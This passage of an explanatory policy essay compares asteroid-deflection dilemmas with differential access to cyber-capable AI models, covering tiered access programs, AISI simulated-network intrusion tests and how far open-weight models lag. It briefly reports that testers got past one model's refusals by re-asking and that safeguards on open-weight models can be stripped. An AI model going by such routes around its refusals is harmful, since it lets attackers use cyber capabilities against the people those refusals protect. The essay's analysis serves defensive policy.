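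The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects the danger to grow if people settle other worlds, according to Founders Pledge's summary of his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Miners and settlers would move asteroids routinely, so the skill would spread. A colony on Mars could bombard Earth without ruining its own climate, which removes the strongest restraint on states today. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity, so Earth would have trouble threatening it in return. Founders Pledge replies that Earth would have better warning systems and deflectors by then, and that a civilization with so much energy would prefer faster weapons, such as beams. The second reply is a reason to worry less about asteroids, but not about war between planets. Nautilus points out that mining could also cause accidents, because companies might move asteroids to make mining them cheaper,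 and something will probably go wrong over centuries of growing traffic.

### A deflection that stops halfway

Russell Schweickart, who flew on Apollo 9 and later chaired a foundation devoted to asteroid deflection, described a different dilemma that arises during a genuine attempt to deflect an asteroid, even if no one intends harm.

Astronomers who predict an impact years ahead cannot say exactly where the asteroid will land, but they can map a "risk corridor" of possible impact points. Wall (2013), in *Deflecting Killer Asteroid Could Be Geopolitical Nightmare*, describes this corridor as a line reaching about halfway around the planet and only a few tens of kilometers wide. Speeding the asteroid up or slowing it down moves the expected impact point along the line until it moves off the Earth. If the spacecraft fails partway, the asteroid lands somewhere else on the line. Schweickart (2008),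 in *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation*, concludes that nobody can remove the risk for everyone without temporarily raising it for some. Governments would also have to choose a direction 10 to 15 years before the impact, often while still unsure that it would happen.

Experts at the 2023 Planetary Defense Conference practiced on an imaginary asteroid that could be deflected east or west. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) explain in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* that the shorter way to move the impact point off the Earth was eastward, over countries in south-eastern Africa that would otherwise have been safe. The westward route was more than twice as long and crossed the Atlantic, the south-central United States and north-western Mexico, but fewer people lived along it. The African countries might well have objected to the eastward route, and it is normally illegal to impose a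 deadly risk on a country without its consent.

In a 2019 exercise, space agencies sent six spacecraft to ram an asteroid heading for the Denver area. The three that arrived pushed most of the asteroid away from Earth, but a 60-meter fragment broke off and headed for New York. Governments could not stop the fragment because they had argued too long about sending a nuclear device as a backup.

In an interview for Energy Daily's *Tugboat As Lifeboat* (2004), Schweickart connected his problem to Sagan's. Once a deflection begins, human choice determines where the asteroid hits if the mission fails, so the negligence, fanaticism or madness that Sagan feared could matter there too. Sagan's problem is easier to manage if deflectors are weak, but Schweickart's is easier to manage if they have spare power, because a push that is too weak leaves the asteroid on course for another country. Early warning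 helps with both, since it gives a weak deflector time to push the asteroid clear of Earth.

### What space agencies did instead

By 2013, according to Wall, astronomers had found about 95 percent of an estimated 980 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide. A decade later, Byers and Boley put the share at well above 90 percent, but at only about 30 percent for asteroids between 140 meters and a kilometer wide. There are about half as many large asteroids as Sagan and Ostro expected, so by their reasoning an attacker with a complete catalog would have a suitable one about every ten years instead of every five.

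NASA designed its 2022 DART test to be modest. It chose Dimorphos because the collision could change the asteroid's small orbit around its companion without much effect on the pair's path around the Sun, and because telescopes on Earth could measure the result. Byers and Boley estimated a velocity change of about 1 millimeter per second, assuming that flying debris would double the force of the collision. The measured 32-minute change in the orbital period implies a little over 2.5 millimeters per second. A push of that size would take roughly 25 years to move an asteroid by one Earth radius, according to the formula $d \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$. An attacker with a single DART could therefore use it only on a small asteroid that was already going to pass extremely close to Earth.

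The unexpected size of the push also shows how deflecting an asteroid differs from aiming one. A push twice as strong as planned would help a defender but would probably make an attacker miss. ESA's Hera spacecraft has gone to study the result, and ESA announced in *Watch live* that the first close-up images would come on November 25, 2026. Knowing how Dimorphos responded should make future deflections easier to predict. It would also make aiming easier, although one asteroid may be a poor guide to another. Byers and Boley also want a test of a slower method, such as using a spacecraft's gravity to tow an asteroid.

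Astronomers resolved the most recent scare with telescopes alone. They discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide, in December 2024, and AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) says that it seemed to have a slim chance of hitting Earth in 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says that it was briefly the most dangerous asteroid found in 20 years. Further tracking ruled out an Earth impact but left a 4.3 percent chance of a collision with the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February 2026, and NASA (2026) now expects it to pass the Moon at 21,200 kilometers. Both risks disappeared because astronomers measured the asteroid's orbit better, which is what Sagan and Ostro hoped a survey would allow them to do before anyone built a deflector.

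Observers send almost all such measurements to a public clearinghouse, the Minor Planet Center, and several independent groups calculate orbits from them. This weakens one of Sagan's scenarios, in which a secretive state tells its engineers that a harmless asteroid is about to hit Earth. The engineers, or anyone abroad, could look up the orbit. The catalog is less useful after someone has secretly changed an asteroid's orbit, because current surveys don't routinely recheck old objects.

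International procedures are less complete, and nobody has settled in advance who would choose which way to push an asteroid. In 2013 the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for a warning network and a group for planning missions. Byers and Boley report that the network has more than 40 members, including Chinese and Russian institutions, all required to share their findings. The planning group brings together 18 space agencies, but it only gives advice and decides by consensus, so one member can block a recommendation. The UN Security Council could make a binding decision if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

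### When poor aim is enough

The deflection dilemma weakens when protecting needs less precision than attacking, because defenders can then build a tool that is accurate enough for them but too inaccurate for most attackers. DART was such a tool, and it was also weak, public and easy for other countries to check. A deflector that could change an asteroid's velocity by 1 meter per second would not have the advantage of being weak. Its poor aim would still protect countries from each other, but it would protect them much less from an attacker who could correct the asteroid's course and didn't care where on Earth it landed.

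Defenders may also need some precision. When an asteroid passes close to Earth, Earth's gravity bends its orbit, and if it passes through one of dozens of small regions called keyholes, it will come back and hit Earth years later. Deflecting an asteroid to prevent one impact could send it through a keyhole. Schweickart therefore wants two spacecraft, one to ram the asteroid and another, a "gravity tractor", to hover beside it and adjust its path. He estimates that the pair could handle about 98 percent of the impact threat without nuclear explosives.

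A gravity tractor is precise but very weak. An attacker might try to make up for the weakness by steering an asteroid through a keyhole, a small region of space where Earth's gravity would bend its path toward a later impact. This would take much less force but far better aim. The Space Review reported that the keyhole that worried astronomers for the 2029 flyby of Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, was 640 meters across, about 20,000 times narrower than Earth. A defender who found Apophis heading for the keyhole would only have to move it a kilometer or so to one side.

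## The case for building defenses first

Waiting keeps people safe only if nobody else builds the dangerous capability in the meantime. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that for many technologies somebody will. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the passage in full. Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many independent powers if a technology had large commercial potential and needed no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals works even if a few factories cheat, but a single release of self-replicating machines could be fatal. He argued that people can instead change how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. This was the original version of differential technology development, and it gave special weight to technologies that protect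 against the dangers posed by other technologies.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed a stronger premise, the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. Scientists often argue against cuts to risky research in a similar way, saying that someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom replied that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding can change all of these. He also noticed that hardly anyone calls research policy futile when a government proposes to increase a budget. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these passages along with the definition from his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". By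 then he put more stress on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

In his chapter *Differential technology development*, Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Both technologies would still have arrived, but far fewer people would have died. If somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway, defenders who wait mostly give up the chance to influence whether it arrives before or after the defenses against it.

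### How one technology lowers another's risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies. They sort the technologies worth speeding up by how each reduces a risk.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock meant to stop unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, and some of the codes may have been all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little if engineers add them late.

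A defensive technology reduces the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing it. For example, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would protect people whether a new member of the family came from an animal or a laboratory. A substitute technology provides the same benefit as the dangerous one with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, carried by a live virus. A carrier that isn't a virus might achieve the same end without anyone releasing an engineered virus.

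Substitutes are the most complete answer to a deflection dilemma because they remove the reason to build the dangerous technology. The dilemma arises with defensive technologies. Sandberg allows for this, since one of his conditions is that engineers can make the protective technology itself safe. An asteroid deflector meets that condition if it is weak but not if it is powerful.

His clearest example of a defense built in the right order is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers foresaw that such computers would break nearly all current encryption, so they began designing replacements before the machines existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have now brought forward their switch to these replacements because of the weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A defense built against one threat was therefore available when a different one appeared, and attackers cannot use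 a stronger cipher to attack others.

### When people can change the timing

The principle is useful only if people can foresee or identify what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that steering can still help late in the spread of some harmful technologies. They later renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), the journal version of their paper.

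Delaying dangerous technologies is the harder part of building defenses first. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, warn that delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the field. Sandberg's survey of past bans also suggests that delay is hard. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. In the 1990s, US export controls failed to contain strong encryption because code is so easy to copy. None of the bans Sandberg studied was completely effective. But Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a door lock is worth having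 even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

Speeding up a defense can be easier. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program probably brought their technologies forward by at least a decade, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Sandberg prefers the example of solar power. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Early subsidies paid for some of those doublings before solar power could compete. He thinks money goes furthest on neglected technologies that improve on something that already works, and he considers unglamorous work a good sign.

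Defense also needs less agreement than restraint. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build a harmful technology, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps good projects. If 20 funders each have only a 5 percent chance of backing a project, it will probably still find a backer. But this is reassuring only if the project is defensive. If 19 funders reject a powerful asteroid deflector as too dangerous, it can still be funded if the twentieth misjudges the danger.

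### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's program adds a political aim. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) defines an attack broadly as anything people do that goes against others' interests and that those others feel they must react to. Defensive technology makes attacks harder or protection easier. Buterin admits that this category has blurred boundaries, but says that freedom does too and people still find it worth pursuing. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) offers a more practical test, and a strong asteroid deflector fails both parts of it: a tool should be better at building and protecting than at destroying, and it should keep people safe without assuming that the right people are in charge.

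The "d" in d/acc also stands for decentralized and democratic. Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. If computers were more secure, governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Buterin also distrusts powerful protectors, and thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He points out that safety laws usually exempt them. When he polled his followers on social media, majorities preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single company, government or international body monopolize it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objects that people who follow the co-founder of a cryptocurrency platform are bound to dislike central control.

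Buterin names four areas of defense. The physical one includes missile defense, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. For biology he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection and vaccines that local facilities can make. The other two areas, cyberdefense and what he calls info-defense, differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but someone who spreads a rumor may be wrong, malicious or ahead of the experts. For info-defense he likes tools such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

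Many of the defenses Buterin lists are of little use to attackers, so decentralizing them carries little risk. For example, the biological defense fund Balvi requires its projects to be open source, and an attacker gains almost nothing from the plans for an air filter. But publishing a program that finds software flaws gives attackers a way to find them too, starting the same day. When a defense can also be used to attack, Buterin's preference for defense can conflict with his preference for decentralization.

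The idea has gained supporters. 80,000 Hours directed listeners of its interview with Buterin to def/acc, a start-up program, and *The d/acc Market Map* (2026) catalogs systems already in use that fit his principles.

Buterin's most persuasive critics came from AI safety. They told him that his program might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that with three years left people must also slow down the dangerous technologies. He accepted much of this in 2025. He proposed making people liable for harm that AI causes. Owners of equipment that an AI hacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he favored a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval each week, and each approval would have to cover all the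 machines.

He called both measures temporary. He thought a laptop would probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Restrictions on large computers therefore give defenders time, which they need to use to build defenses that will still work after the restrictions stop being effective.

### Two projects compared

Speeding up a defense gets harder to justify when the work also helps attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A would cut the success of today's attacks by 30 percent, but it would also create tools that would raise attackers' capability by 20 percent if they spread. Project B would cut the success of attacks by only 15 percent and give attackers nothing. The choice depends on whether Project A's extra protection outweighs the risk that its tools spread.

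Let today's attacks cause 1 unit of harm a year. Assume that the extra capability adds 0.2 units a year through new kinds of attack that neither defense can stop, and that the tools spread, if they do, as soon as Project A is finished. If $p$ is the chance that they spread, the expected harm per year is

$$H_A = 1 - 0.3 + 0.2\,p \qquad\qquad H_B = 1 - 0.15$$

Project A is better when $p$ is below 75 percent. If the tools are certain to spread, harm falls to 0.9 with Project A and to 0.85 with Project B.

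If attackers would have developed the same tools on their own after $T$ years, only the extra harm before then counts against Project A. Suppose both defenses stay useful for ten years. Over that time, Project B prevents 1.5 units of harm and Project A prevents $3 - 0.2\,p\,T$. The table gives the total for Project A.

| Chance that the tools spread | Attackers get them anyway after 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years or more |
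|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 | 2.75 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Project B is better only when the tools are certain to spread and attackers would otherwise have waited eight years or more. With Buterin's gap of five years, Project A is better even if its tools are certain to leak. These results illustrate the argument for building first, which is that a capability coming soon anyway does little extra harm by coming sooner.

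The table assumes, however, that everyone at risk gets the defense immediately. If a defense reaches only a share $q$ of the targets and stays useful for $N$ years, Project A is better when

$$0.2\,p\,T < 0.15\,q\,N$$

If half the targets never install the defense, $q$ is 0.5, and with a gap of five years Project A is the better choice only if the chance of a leak is below 75 percent. Attackers can adopt a leaked tool without an installation campaign, so slow installation favors the harmless project.

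The result also depends on whether the defense works against the attacks it makes possible. If Project A stopped 30 percent of the new attacks as well, harm would be $0.7 \times 1.2 = 0.84$ even if a leak were certain. That is slightly less than Project B's 0.85, so Project A would be better however likely a leak was. For a real defense with two uses, whether it stops the attacks it enables may be the most useful thing to find out.

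In the table, Project A prevents some harm in every case. A funder who compared it only with doing nothing would therefore always approve it, even when Project B would have done more good. The averages are also a poor guide to catastrophes. If a leaked tool could cause an unrecoverable disaster in its first year, nine later years of better protection wouldn't make up for it.

### Is it really a defense?

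People have often misjudged what a technology would do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to build a stealth bomber.

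Nielsen objects that the category of defensive technology is unclear, even to well-informed people. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines save lives, but they could also protect an army that was about to release a disease. Bostrom listed some kinds of geoengineering among the technologies not to develop, while others regard geoengineering as protection against climate change. In Nielsen's experience, some people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Bostrom's original paper included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people manage other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, though he also finds it plausible that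 defenders will need it.

Sandberg answers that some forecasts are much easier than others. People can anticipate a danger when it follows from a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes a virus more contagious. Forecasting is also easier when a technology improves steadily, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions, and when it is adopted slowly, because they have time to watch what happens. The asteroid deflector was an easy case because Sagan and his colleagues could calculate its potential for misuse decades before anyone moved an asteroid.

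AI is harder to classify in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. A funder who judged all flaw-finding models by it would have called them defensive and been wrong about Mythos Preview. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups repeatedly evaluate a technology, which seems the minimum for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

A vague category is also easy to abuse. Buterin complains that some people call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". His own program leaves some room for this, because it promotes both technology that favors defense and technology that distributes power, and a project can distribute power without favoring defense. The temptation to abuse the category is stronger when people believe a technology is inevitable. Bostrom imagines a device that slightly benefits its inventors but does greater harm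 to everyone. Even fairly altruistic people may decide to build it and take the benefit if they are convinced that someone will build it anyway.

A builder who calls a project defensive should be able to say which attacks it would stop, what attackers could take from it, and how soon they would have that anyway. All three are hard to estimate, but a builder who can't give even a rough range has not yet made the case for building first.

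### Rivals, markets and recipes for ruin

If rivals refuse to slow down, the half of the program that depends on delay fails. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when competing states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable. Bitter rivalry between capable states is more dangerous. Advocates of defense can reply that a country doesn't need its rival's permission to install air filters or replace weak encryption. Because those defenses threaten nobody, the reply is strong, but it is weak for a missile shield.

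Defenses also need funding. Nielsen observes that markets provide safety well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. After three de Havilland Comet jets crashed, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets do worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, and protection against pandemics has these problems. Nielsen says the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks Buterin has not explained how to make safety more profitable. Buterin's proposals include liability and new ways of funding public goods, one of which uses AI models to extend a small human jury's judgments to thousands of projects. Until such proposals work on a large scale, the defenses that are safest to speed up may be among the hardest to fund.

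Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. For some of them, ignorance may be the only possible protection. Buterin's program includes no method for preserving that ignorance, and researchers looking for a defense could discover the recipe themselves, which makes waiting attractive again. But if the completion conjecture is true, somebody will eventually find the recipe, and waiting can only postpone the discovery.

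## The case for giving defenders access first

Postponing a dangerous capability does more good if defenders can use it in the meantime. Some defenses can't be separated from the attacks they make possible, but even if somebody is going to build them anyway, people can still influence who gets them first. A software maintainer who gets a flaw-finding model six months before criminals do can spend those months on repairs. Deliberately giving defenders this head start is called differential access.

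The term comes from *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report offers AI developers three approaches, which become stricter as a model's cyber capabilities grow. Under "promote access", the developer makes a lower-risk capability openly available and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer controls who gets a medium-risk capability and gives some defenders priority. Under "deny by default", only selected defenders get the capability.

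Even the strictest approach gives someone the capability, whereas Sagan wanted nobody to have a deflector. IAPS also asks developers to consider a defender's role and how mature its security work is. An organization gets little use from a model that writes exploits if nobody there can read them.

### From fifty partners to three tiers

Anthropic's first program for Mythos Preview was close to "deny by default". In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the model through Project Glasswing. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners,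 Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Many of the new partners maintain software that other organizations run, so a repair by one partner can protect millions of people who never use the model. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

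Under the three tiers that Anthropic introduced on October 6, by contrast, everyone in the program can use the same models, and the tier determines how much risky work the safeguards allow. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
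| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

Glasswing's members moved to the top tier. People outside the program can still use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code and patch known flaws.

An individual researcher applies with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence of real work, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw, and attest that it runs background checks and uses phishing-resistant logins. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and damage to the physical world. Anthropic keeps users' data to watch for misuse, but organizations that are already exempt from data retention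 can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves Anthropic less to inspect.

OpenAI gave more people access from the start than Anthropic did. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's release to about 40 organizations with OpenAI's plan to give more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks. OpenAI's current program, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for individuals, companies and governments and a Red tier for approved businesses. Blue users get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's older models, but only Red users can get them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Access to a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others, and the normal safeguards stay in place until an approved user chooses to relax them. When OpenAI introduced trusted access, it said that automated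 monitors would look for suspicious activity.

The two companies started with very different approaches but now have similar systems. Both give most defenders moderate access quickly and reserve the most dangerous work for organizations they have vetted closely.

### Governments as users and gatekeepers

Governments have taken part from early on. OpenAI gave American and British government testers GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited access to the cyber capabilities of its Astra model in September, the US government was in the small group with full access. OpenAI declined to name the organizations in the group. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

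A June 2026 executive order went further, calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

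Thirty days is enough for an agency to test a model and warn the operators of important systems, but probably not enough for the operators to fix much. The government that gets early access also conducts cyberattacks. Other countries can't tell whether it is using a model for attack or defense, so the program may not reassure them any more than a secret asteroid deflector would.

The export-control episode exposed a different weakness. A defender who relied on either model would have lost 19 days of work, about a sixth of a four-month lead, while an attacker using some other model would have been unaffected.

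There is still a good argument for more government involvement. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that companies design their programs without a full picture of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence. At the time, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators also seemed less involved than large technology firms. War on the Rocks has published a proposal to give such defenders verified and logged access to full-strength tools, and to admit more of them quickly in an emergency.

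### What the simulated networks measured

The value of a head start depends on how strong the new models are and how soon attackers get something similar. Some of the best evidence on both comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023.

One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, AISI had planted weaknesses there, nobody was defending the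 network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI built harder networks over the following months. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could find a way through a well-designed company network that had no deliberately planted route through it. The table combines AISI's results with figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

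| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

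The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are still a small sample, because a model that succeeds only about 80 percent of the time would achieve that roughly one time in fifteen. Even so, the change since April is very large. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Conditions in the Zero Energy test also favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes the same point about safeguards.

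The missing security team is probably the most important of these caveats, since a real team would have had 15 hours in a typical run to notice an intruder. Safeguards, by contrast, protect people only while a company controls access to the model. Anyone with an open-weight model of the same strength could remove them, and would then work under much the same conditions as AISI's testers.

### How long the lead lasts

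In its most recent estimate, from July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the four-month figure on 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap was narrowing.

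The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

AISI's estimate may slightly understate what the open models can do, because AISI did little to get the best performance out of them. AISI also warns that the open models' past progress doesn't show whether they will make the same large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, still trailed the leading American models when AISI and its US counterpart tested it in July.

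A lag of a few months means a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months lets defenders' models handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers' models can. That lead doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit a flaw the target hasn't fixed.

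Each month a company spends deciding whom to admit also shortens the defenders' lead. The table shows how much of the lead would have remained for each group of defenders if open models reached the level of Mythos Preview four to seven months after its announcement on April 7. The last column uses Anthropic's June 2 forecast that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

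| Defenders | Date of announcement | Lead if open models trail by 4 to 7 months | Lead by Anthropic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| Second Glasswing group | June 2 | 2 to 5 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Applicants to the three tiers | October 6 | Between 2 months too late and 1 month | 2 to 8 months |

Defenders who joined in October therefore got little or no lead from Mythos Preview, but they also got newer and stronger models, which gave them a new lead. So defenders who join late can stay ahead of attackers' tools, but they have had less time to fix the vulnerabilities those tools can already find.

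### What a delay buys

Sagan could recommend waiting because the danger from asteroids doesn't grow during a delay, whereas rivals keep developing flaw-finding models. GPT-5.5 appeared in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two about equally capable. AISI also concluded that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company would therefore have to stop improving its models at ordinary programming to be sure it didn't build another model with these abilities. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, it would have removed one possible source of leaks, but defenders would have had no such model to use before GPT-5.5 arrived.

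A delay in this case helps only to the extent that defenders use the time. Sagan's reasoning would apply again if all the companies able to build such a model stopped together, but a company that paused alone would mostly give up its share of the head start.

### Defenders who are not on the list

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, it had only about 200 partners in just over 15 countries, or roughly one partner for every thousand expected to need access.

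Jim Zemlin leads the Linux Foundation, one of Glasswing's launch partners. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) writes that the best security tools used to be a luxury for organizations with large budgets, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software had to manage alone. He supports the project because it gives maintainers free access. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, is more critical, and argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting such models can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

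The main reply is that organizations without access still benefit from the repairs. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, a hospital in a country with no partners can install the same fix for free. This works well for widely shared software, but it helps much less with the hospital's own problems, such as a badly configured server or an old scanner that no company still supports.

Anthropic has also opened Defense Access to applications from individual maintainers, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects. But applicants still need a paid plan and, from December 15, a phishing-resistant login method. A clinic without technical staff may not meet these requirements, and wouldn't know how to use the model if it did. In Lawfare, the researchers who coined "differential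 access" complain that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most. They are right that this is the harder part of the problem. A poor hospital would probably gain more from someone to maintain its systems than from an account with Anthropic.

### Who decides what a defender is

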